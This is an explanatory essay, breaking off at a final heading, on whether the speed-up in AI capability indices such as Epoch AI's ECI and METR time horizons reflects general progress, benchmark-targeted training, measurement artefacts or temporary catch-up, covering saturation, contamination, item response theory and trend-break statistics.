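# Is measured AI acceleration general progress, or the result of training on benchmarked tasks?

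## What it means to say that AI progress has sped up

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and a capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. One such index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI estimates for each AI model. The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that, which leaves open the question of what became faster.

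The points have no natural meaning. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Gaining those 20 points takes two and a half years at the earlier pace and sixteen months at the later one. *Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI's guide to the measure, treats a change of slope as faster or slower progress. It also acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, so that the index overestimates some models. The faster pace could mean that models began to improve faster at everything, that they did so only at the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, or that the benchmarks changed while the models went on improving as before.

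### Benchmarks and why they wear out

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes the traditional way to make a benchmark. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, let developers do anything they like with the training set, and rank the resulting models on the test set. The ranking is meaningful only if the test set stays out of training. Critics also cite Goodhart's law, the warning that a statistical measure becomes less reliable once people compete on it.

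Benchmarks also become saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point where a benchmark no longer reliably separates the best models and their scores approach the highest level observed. The paper measures this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the error expected for a benchmark of that size. Suppose the two scores are 92% and 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 items. The method deliberately counts only the square root of the number of items, here 100, so the expected error of the gap is about 4 points. The 2-point gap is smaller than that error, and the benchmark falls in the "high" saturation band. A fifth-best score of 80% would put the same benchmark in the lowest band.

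By this measure, nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks showed saturation, and older benchmarks were more saturated. The count is less reliable than the ranking. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items instead of its square root, the ranking barely changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. They also found that keeping test data private made little difference, but this result is weak because the sample included only four private benchmarks.

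Developers and evaluators have to keep replacing their tests. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark stays useful for one to three years, and its mathematics scores show why. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American mathematics competition. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems and 27% on FrontierMath, a much harder collection. GPT-4's GSM8K score was already so high that the test could measure little of the improvement between the two models. An index links old tests to new ones through models that were scored on both, so the tests it is based on keep changing.

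### How developers make a model, and which tasks suit the method

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining. The model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the developer adjusts its parameters after each error. This stage does not reward the model for finishing tasks. The pretraining loss is the model's average error on text kept out of training, and lower is better.

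Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the grader can be a short program that compares two numbers. For a coding task, it can run the code against a set of tests. The main advantage of these checkable tasks is that a developer can grade millions of attempts without asking people to judge them. Legal strategy and management advice are harder to grade because they need expert judges, experts disagree, and the outcome may take months to appear.

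In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. The release only roughly matches the bend in the ECI, which is estimated to have come five months earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also warns that several changes arrived within the same few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning and let models spend more computation on each answer, and the bend alone is not enough to separate the effects of these two changes.

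### Four explanations

*General acceleration* means models began to improve faster across tasks, including tasks that nobody benchmarks or trains for. Better pretraining could cause this, and reinforcement learning could too if habits a model learns on mathematics problems, such as checking an intermediate result, carry over to other work.

*Narrow acceleration* is also a real gain, but only in the skills developers target. Epoch AI takes seriously the possibility that the acceleration is narrow. Three of the four measures it examined sped up, and all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that has not been a focus of reinforcement learning. One would expect this pattern from a narrow gain, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results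 from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in pace with much confidence.

A *measurement artefact* is a change in the measured pace of progress that comes from the tests or the statistics. For example, if an index averages coding and general knowledge equally, and models gain 10 points a year in coding and 4 in knowledge, the index rises by 7 points a year. If its makers then add new coding benchmarks until coding counts for 80%, the index rises by 8.8 points a year, about a quarter faster, even though models are improving at the same rate as before in both skills. The ECI is not a simple average, but it can also tilt towards the skills that its newest and hardest benchmarks test.

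The remaining possibility is a *temporary catch-up*. A new training method starts from a low base, and developers can scale it up cheaply until it makes up a large part of the training cost. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, multiplying it by a hundred roughly doubles the total cost, but multiplying it by another hundred raises the total about fiftyfold. Progress could be quick while scaling is cheap and then fall back towards its old pace. Models would remain better than the old trend implied, but the gap would stop growing. This account is weakened by its assumption that the method stays as expensive as it was. If developers learn to get more from each unit of computation, they can keep scaling the method cheaply for longer.

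Several of these explanations can be true at once. General and narrow acceleration differ in the range of tasks that improve, while a catch-up is temporary and can be either general or narrow. An artefact can add to the slope in any of these cases. The seven extra points a year on the ECI could come partly from real coding skill, partly from new benchmarks and partly from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning.

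AI that speeds up AI research is a possible cause of either general or narrow acceleration, though it is sometimes presented as a rival explanation. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats the speed of progress and its cause separately. The policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires that overall progress run at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and separately that the automation of research plausibly explain this better than extra computing power does. Automated research could well produce a narrow gain, because an AI system that runs experiments needs a score to improve, and the available scores are mostly benchmarks.

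### Four grades of targeting

"Training on the benchmark" covers practices that affect a model in very different ways. Targeting, in the broad sense, means directing training, data or engineering towards the skills that benchmarks measure.

**Leaked test items.** Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers are in the training data, so a model can score well from memory. Deliberately using test items is cheating, but accidental leakage from the web distorts the score in the same way. In *Position*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) urge developers to report such overlap. They point out that most models have no public figures on it and that third parties cannot measure it directly without the training data.

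**Practice on near-copies.** The developer buys or generates new training tasks that closely resemble the test, rather than training on the test itself. According to the essay *State of play of AI progress*, laboratories very commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for data that "looks practically identical" to the tests, though this is a commentator's description and gives no count. Searching for identical sentences is not enough to rule out near-copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking first for matching passages, then for near-duplicates, and finally for tasks with the same meaning in different words.

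**Training on the same kind of task** means that a model practises multiple-choice questions in general, or bug-fixing in general. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "not a malpractice", and practice is a reasonable way for a model to learn a skill such as fixing bugs. But it distorts comparisons over time. Among 56 models, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, after adjusting for pretraining compute. When the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on the relevant kind of task, both leads disappeared.

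A further experiment suggests that leaked questions were not the main reason. The newer models had no apparent advantage on two other benchmarks until the researchers rewrote those benchmarks in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, which is a narrower skill than their scores implied.

The choice of benchmarks can favor what models were trained on, without any change to the models themselves. A developer can report the tests on which its model does well, and the makers of an index can add tests in fields where models are advancing, often for the good reason that models already score near the maximum on the old ones. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations and collects independent ones to limit the effect of selective reporting. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, observes that benchmarks also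 shape the direction of AI development.

Each practice supports a different explanation. Leaked test items and a convenient choice of benchmarks produce an artefact. Training on the same kind of task as the test produces at least a narrow acceleration, and possibly a general one if the skill transfers. The effect of training on near-copies of test items depends on how close the copies are. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks that measures whether AI agents learn from experience, addresses a similar problem. It warns that improvement may be only reuse of a template if the practice tasks demonstrate the exact test procedure, and that a failure to improve proves nothing if they have nothing in common with the test. It therefore spreads individual rules across five practice tasks and combines them in new ways in five test tasks, so that an agent has to have learned the rules themselves.

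### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about evidence from outside the index. In the table, an "altered test" is a familiar benchmark with new numbers, wording or format.

| Explanation | Tasks nobody targets | Altered tests | Pretraining loss | Later slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General acceleration | Improve faster too | Gains survive | Falls faster if the gain began in pretraining; otherwise may not change | Stays steep while the cause lasts |
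| Narrow acceleration | Keep roughly their old pace | Gains survive small changes and shrink as the task moves away from what developers trained | Need not change, or falls faster only on targeted material such as code | Stays steep only where developers keep targeting |
| Measurement artefact | Keep their old pace | Gains vanish if leaked items caused them; they survive if the choice of benchmarks did | Does not change | Shifts when the benchmarks or the statistical model change |
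| Temporary catch-up | May improve faster for a while | Gains survive | Does not change if the new method acts after pretraining | Returns towards the old pace |

Tasks that nobody targets come closest to separating a general gain from a narrow one, but they are also the hardest to find, since a task with a good scoring rule tends to become a target. Altered tests are easy to make and catch memorised answers, but a model with a real but narrow skill will pass them. If pretraining loss falls faster than before, the change is hard to attribute to reinforcement learning, which comes later. If it falls at the same rate, every row of the table remains possible. The later slope takes years to observe, and a new cause of acceleration can hide the end of a catch-up.

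### The speed-ups of 2024 and 2026

That last problem matters now because a second speed-up seems to have begun before anyone could see how the first would end. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's progress in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the change. The comparison period falls almost entirely after the 2024 bend, so this doubling comes on top of the earlier one. Outsiders cannot fully retrace the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October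 2026* (2026) discloses. The public index also suggests a speed-up. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

Pretraining loss gives a reason to treat the 2024 and 2026 speed-ups separately. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The fitted trend bends only once, in February 2026, and not in 2024. The data cover one developer and one kind of text, so they cannot show how general either speed-up was. But an explanation based on reinforcement learning alone, whether as a narrow gain or as a catch-up, fits the 2024 speed-up much better than the 2026 one.

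## Building one capability scale from many benchmarks

The 2024 and 2026 speed-ups both appear on a capability scale that Epoch AI infers from scores on dozens of benchmarks. Any given model lacks scores on most of them. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It adapts item response theory, a family of statistical methods that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. These methods estimate the test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty jointly.

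### From scattered scores to a single number

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own evaluations, which test all models the same way, and others came from outside sources whose test conditions varied. The researchers dropped any model with three or fewer scores because such models do little to connect one benchmark with another.

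They then assumed that every score follows the same formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, also called its discrimination. The function σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. Ho and colleagues chose this curve because it is simple and because benchmark scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as training compute grows.

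Suppose models A and B take a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1. A scores 27% and B scores 88%, so A's capability is −1 and B's is +2. B then scores 27% on a harder benchmark, also with slope 1. That score means B is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, which must be 3. Model C scores 50% on the harder benchmark, so its capability is also 3. This places C 4 units above A, even though they never took the same benchmark. The formula also gives their expected scores on the benchmarks they didn't take, which are about 2% for A on the harder one and 95% for C on the easier one.

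This example takes the slopes as given, but in practice they also have to be estimated from the data. If the harder benchmark had a slope of 2, B's 27% would put its difficulty at 2.5, and the gap between A and C would shrink to 3.5 units. The three models' scores fit both versions perfectly. The whole scale depends on models that took more than one test, and a fourth model that took both could show which version is right. If it scored 95% on the easier test, it would sit at 3, and if it also scored 50% on the harder one, the harder test would have to have a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1.

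The real fit has 255 unknowns: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together until the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible. Ho and colleagues also add regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values that keeps estimates based on little data from becoming extreme. Even so, they suspect that the fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models have done well on these benchmarks yet, so most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

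The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The ECI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, which makes one of the paper's units worth about 24 ECI points.

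To estimate uncertainty, Ho and colleagues moved one model's estimated capability away from its best-fit value until the error of the whole fit grew by 5%. The resulting error bars show how tightly the scores constrain an estimate, but they do not give the probability that the true value lies inside them. They also compared the formula's predicted scores with the actual ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. That is a good result for a single number per model, but the formula had been fitted to those same scores.

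### The index in late 2026

The ECI now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, all released in 2023 or later, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for random guessing and faulty questions. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test yields 25%, so 25% becomes 0% and 62.5% becomes 50%. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers, so the highest achievable score there was 57%, and 28.5% becomes 50%. If a model has several settings, such as different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI uses the best score.

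In 2026 Epoch AI kept the same formula but replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the reason was to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the new fit produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. A model's published ECI is the mean of its plausible capability values, and its 90% credible interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

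WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Because of this difference, when a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. In an average of raw scores, the ARC-AGI gain would count more than twice as much as the WeirdML gain. Both gains correspond to the same 10-point rise in ECI, provided the slopes are right.

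Capability estimates are less certain when they come from saturated benchmarks. Using a simplified model of the ECI, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would place a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, while 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. The logistic curve relating capability to score is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%, so the same noise in the score produces about five times as much uncertainty in the capability estimate.

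Perfect scores need special treatment, because no finite capability has an expected score of exactly 100%. Epoch AI records them as 99.9%. The new fit uses the logarithm of a score's distance from 100%, so recording them as 99.99% instead would make that distance ten times smaller and can change the estimates. Tim H (2026) objects to the method on these grounds in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Epoch AI only includes models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which should limit the problem but cannot remove it entirely, because those models keep their perfect scores.

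Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so adding a benchmark can also change the score of an old model that nobody has re-evaluated. Epoch AI expects such changes to be slight. The method also has no neutral way to weight benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. They used whole-benchmark averages because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

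### The general factor and the "Claudiness" factor

A single capability number makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Factor methods test this on a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, with each column rescaled to the same average and spread. In principal component analysis, the most common of these methods, the first component is the weighted sum of columns that varies most between models. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation.

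If K benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first principal component explains a share of the variance equal to (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. That share is 75% for two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5, but ten benchmarks need a correlation of about 0.72 to reach it. A high percentage from a few benchmarks therefore indicates a weaker correlation than the same percentage from many.

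In human intelligence testing, the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance, and psychologists call it *g*, for general intelligence. Results for AI models are mostly higher:

- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, with 7% for the second component.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for a single factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks.
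- Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found nearly 80% in models that had gone through pretraining only. Their second component emphasised mathematics and coding.
- Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), put the general factor at 65.6% across 12 tests.

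In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues instead found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated with language modelling at 0.43 and with reasoning at 0.51, so the three-factor result is compatible with a weaker general factor underlying all three.

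Benchmark scores correlate partly because later models do better at almost everything, so even two unrelated skills would look closely related in data spanning several years. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, and the figure is almost as high between categories (0.68) as within them (0.79). In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI cautions that long time ranges raise such correlations.

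Krakauer tried to reduce this effect by analysing shorter periods separately. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Models may therefore have become more specialised at about the time the index sped up. However, the later period contains only four models, and the best models were already close to the maximum on some of these tests, which weakens correlations even without specialisation.

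The clearest evidence on the second component comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which Greg Burnham wrote for Epoch AI in late 2025 using the data behind the ECI. The first component explained about half the variance, less than in most of the smaller collections, and its largest weights were all positive. The second component was only borderline significant. Its weights were positive for tests of using computers and doing office tasks, and negative for tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

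The errors in the Rosetta Stone fit show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, than its general capability predicted. On GeoBench, which tests image-based geography, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The two analyses share most of their data, so their agreement adds little independent support, but the pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding.

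Burnham uses this to distinguish two possible reasons for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Burnham regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since extra work on coding did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a contingent world, faster progress on the benchmarked skills alone would be enough to make the general factor rise faster. Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that has stayed out of the training data, to see whether scores still follow the general factor. However, outsiders do not know what would be unusual for a given model.

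The general factor also depends on who takes the tests. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so they have no single place on a difficulty scale that includes both. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which tries to add human baselines to the ECI, therefore replaces the single scale with four skill axes.

### Time horizons use human time as the measure of difficulty

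METR's time horizon comes from a closely related model. The main difference is that METR measures the difficulty of each task by how long skilled people take to complete it. AI models then attempt the same tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, writes the formula as

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

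where t is the human completion time and h is the model's 50% time horizon. If t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%. The logarithm of h takes the place of capability in the ECI formula, and the logarithm of t takes the place of difficulty. The slope α describes how quickly a particular AI model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, whereas in the ECI it belongs to the benchmark.

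A hypothetical model with a time horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.7 for each doubling of task length should succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. It should succeed at 80% of tasks that take about 30 minutes, which is its 80% time horizon. All these figures come from one fitted curve, so an unusual result on short tasks can change the estimate for long ones.

Ho and colleagues checked whether their capability scale agreed with time horizons. They fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and kept the rest for validation. The relationship explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. A one-unit increase in capability corresponded to a horizon about 40 times longer, so each doubling corresponded to roughly 4.5 ECI points,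 close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 5 points when it launched the index. The check would be less independent today, because the ECI now includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks.

The relationship also means that the same progress can look linear on the ECI and exponential in the time horizon. If the horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, a rise of 15 points a year is an eightfold increase in the horizon each year. Lewis finds much the same pattern in METR's own data, where completing an extra 6% of the tasks goes with about one doubling of the horizon.

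### What a point is worth

Bogaart and colleagues reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The order of the three models is hardly in doubt, but it is much less certain that the later gap is larger, because that depends on how the logistic curve converts benchmark scores into distances.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 75% and 95% on the same benchmark. In percentage points, progress slowed from 25 in the first year to 20 in the second. On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, the same scores correspond to capabilities of 0, 1.1 and 2.9, which keeps the ranking but means progress sped up by about two thirds.

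Measuring pace requires an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale, and compares it to IQ, where testers convert ranks into a bell curve with a fixed spread. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal because of that conversion, and nobody has discovered that they represent equal amounts of intelligence. In the ECI, the logistic curve determines which steps count as equal.

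Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit the data practically as well as the logistic curve, so the data provide little basis for choosing another curve. Lewis considers this a relatively minor problem because a different curve would mostly affect small gaps between models and wouldn't change the broad picture.

A more serious problem is the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, apart from their position and slope. Suppose progress slows down, but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last. Small improvements then produce large jumps in score, and the results can look much like steady progress on ordinary benchmarks. The fit can separate the two cases only by assuming that the curves for chess puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks all share one shape. If each benchmark may have its own shape, the scores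 still determine a ranking, but not the distances within it. Lewis also suspects that a change in the benchmarks contributed to the 2024 speed-up.

One solution would be to use only benchmarks with the same slope. Each unit of capability would then multiply a model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every test, much as a given gap in chess ratings implies the same odds whoever is playing. Lewis accepts that this could produce a real interval scale, but it would measure success at answering benchmark questions, and ability at mathematics or programming might rise faster or slower. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that evaluators should state and defend the theory behind their numbers, because ability estimates depend on the choice of statistical model. Under item response theory, two AI models with equal accuracy can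 receive different estimates if they fail on different questions.

Epoch AI defends its scale as linear. It writes that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, so it uses the slope to measure the pace of progress. It does not claim that everything people care about is linear in ECI points, and gives time horizons as an exception. This is a reasonable way to read the index, but "impressive" is a weak standard, and it did poorly in an early test. Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people were less impressed by it. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, or that sparse data distorted the estimates for the earliest models. Lewis's simpler explanation is that distances on the scale do not have to match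 people's impressions.

Taking time horizons as the true scale of capability has a stranger consequence. The 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, so that single update would count as a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis suggests that horizons may grow exponentially because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder. METR's own engineers, for example, were about ten times faster than its hired test-takers on tasks from METR's codebase, but it would be odd to conclude that they were ten times as capable. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon is the better measure of capability. Lewis presents this as a matter of interpretation, since either scale works equally well with the numbers.

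Some comparisons of pace hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. If one developer takes 12 months to get from 130 to 150 and another takes 18, the first was faster over that range, even if the scale is stretched or compressed. This doesn't work for comparing the best models' pace over time, because they pass through each part of the scale only once. Saying that they improved faster after April 2024 than before requires assuming that a point in the 130s and 140s represents as much progress as a point lower on the scale.

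## Testing whether the trend has changed pace

Even if an ECI point represents the same amount of progress across the scale, a claim that progress sped up depends on which models the analyst includes, which curves they fit and how they compare the fits. These choices matter because there is little data. Epoch AI's first estimate of the 2024 speed-up, from about 8 points a year to about 15, used 17 models.

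### Which models to count

Most trend estimates use only models that scored higher than everything released before them. This leaves out the many small, cheap models that developers never meant to set records. But a record is often partly luck. Every score contains some error, and the highest of several scores is the one most likely to be too high. Suppose all models released in a given half-year are equally capable, and their scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of two scores will be about 1 point too high on average, and the best of ten about 3 points too high. If developers go from two releases per half-year to ten, the record will rise by about 2 points on average without any improvement in the models.

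Frequent releases can inflate the pace in another way. Suppose the best model inside the laboratories improves by 1 point a month for two years. Developers release a model on the first day, then every six months during the first year and every month during the second. The best public score rises by 6 points in the first year and 17 in the second, because the newest public model is almost six months old at the end of the first year and only a month old at the end of the second.

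Release schedules changed in this period. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, no model beat GPT-4's score for almost a year after March 2023. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models set records.

To check whether such choices affected the result, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways for an April 2026 study of whether capabilities had accelerated:

- record-setters only;
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record;
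- the best score available on each day;
- the same daily series, but with a straight line between one record and the next instead of a flat stretch followed by a jump.

In the example above, the straight lines between records would give the correct 12 points for each year. Choosing models by name reduces the effect of luck on the records, since a model's name doesn't depend on its score. The study reached the same broad conclusions with all four versions, so the release schedule is unlikely to be the main reason for the speed-up.

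### One line or two

For its first estimate, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 record-setters. It then fitted this formula:

ECI(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the release date and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint, where the last term is zero, and b + c after it. A program tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

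Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because c can be zero. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) correct for this by adding a penalty for each quantity the fit estimates. Lower values are better. A breakpoint adds two quantities, c and τ, which with 17 models add a total penalty of 4 under AIC and just under 6 under BIC. The two lines still scored better, with 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. Epoch AI converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are 5.7 times as probable with a breakpoint as without one.

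This is moderate evidence, and probably a little weaker than the number implies. The search had thousands of chances to find a date that happened to fit the random scatter in 17 scores, but the penalty for estimating the date is the same as for any other quantity.

Epoch AI also bootstrapped the result. It resampled the original data at random to make 2,000 new datasets, in which some models appeared more than once and others not at all, and repeated the analysis on each. Two lines did better than one by AIC in 90% of the datasets and by BIC in about 80%. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope and 13 to 18 for the later one. The data support a speed-up much more strongly than any particular size or date for it. It could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and could have begun at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

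The breakpoint may reflect a gradual acceleration rather than a specific event. Epoch AI acknowledges that this first analysis did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve. If progress had sped up gradually over the whole four years, fitting two lines would still have produced a breakpoint, most likely near the middle of the period. The middle was December 2023, which is well inside the interval.

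### Telling a jump from a steeper slope

A one-off improvement can also look like a faster pace. Suppose an index starts at 100 and gains 6 points a year, reaching 112 after two years. A new training method might then add 6 points at once, with growth continuing at 6 points a year. Alternatively, the pace might double to 12 points a year without any jump.

| End of year | Jump of 6 points, same pace | No jump, double the pace |
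|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 | 112 |
| 3 | 124 | 124 |
| 4 | 130 | 136 |
| 5 | 136 | 148 |

The jump is a level shift, and the lasting change of pace is a slope change. These scores can't distinguish the two after one year, but after three years they differ by 12 points. Two lines that must meet at the breakpoint cannot represent a jump, so fitting them turns the jump into extra slope. If the second line starts at 112, its best-fit slope for the level shift is 9.6 points a year with two years of new data and 8.6 with three, so the false speed-up fades slowly.

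Epoch AI's later analysis avoids this problem. It fits one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models without reasoning, and the lines don't have to meet. On data from 1 September 2026, the ECI rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for the others. The reasoning line also started higher, at 137.3 against about 132.6 for the other line when the first reasoning models appeared on 12 September 2024. That 4.7-point gap equals roughly nine months of progress at the slower pace, and by the end of February 2025 it had grown to 8.3 points.

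The level shift may explain why the first analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before reasoning models appeared. A fit that doesn't allow a jump has to steepen early to reach the reasoning models' level by the autumn. The two later lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards.

However, the same scores suggest that ordinary models had already sped up. Their highest score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year, up to GPT-4.5. The rate of 6 points a year is an average over both periods, and 14 points a year is a much smaller acceleration when compared with the 11 points of the second period alone.

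Much of this depends on GPT-4's score of 126.2, which has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. Epoch AI puts the June 2023 version at only 121.9. If the original GPT-4 was really that weak, ordinary models gained between 4 and 5 points in the supposedly flat year, and the change in 2024 was less abrupt. There is also no way to see how ordinary models would have continued, because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

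### Eight curves on four measures

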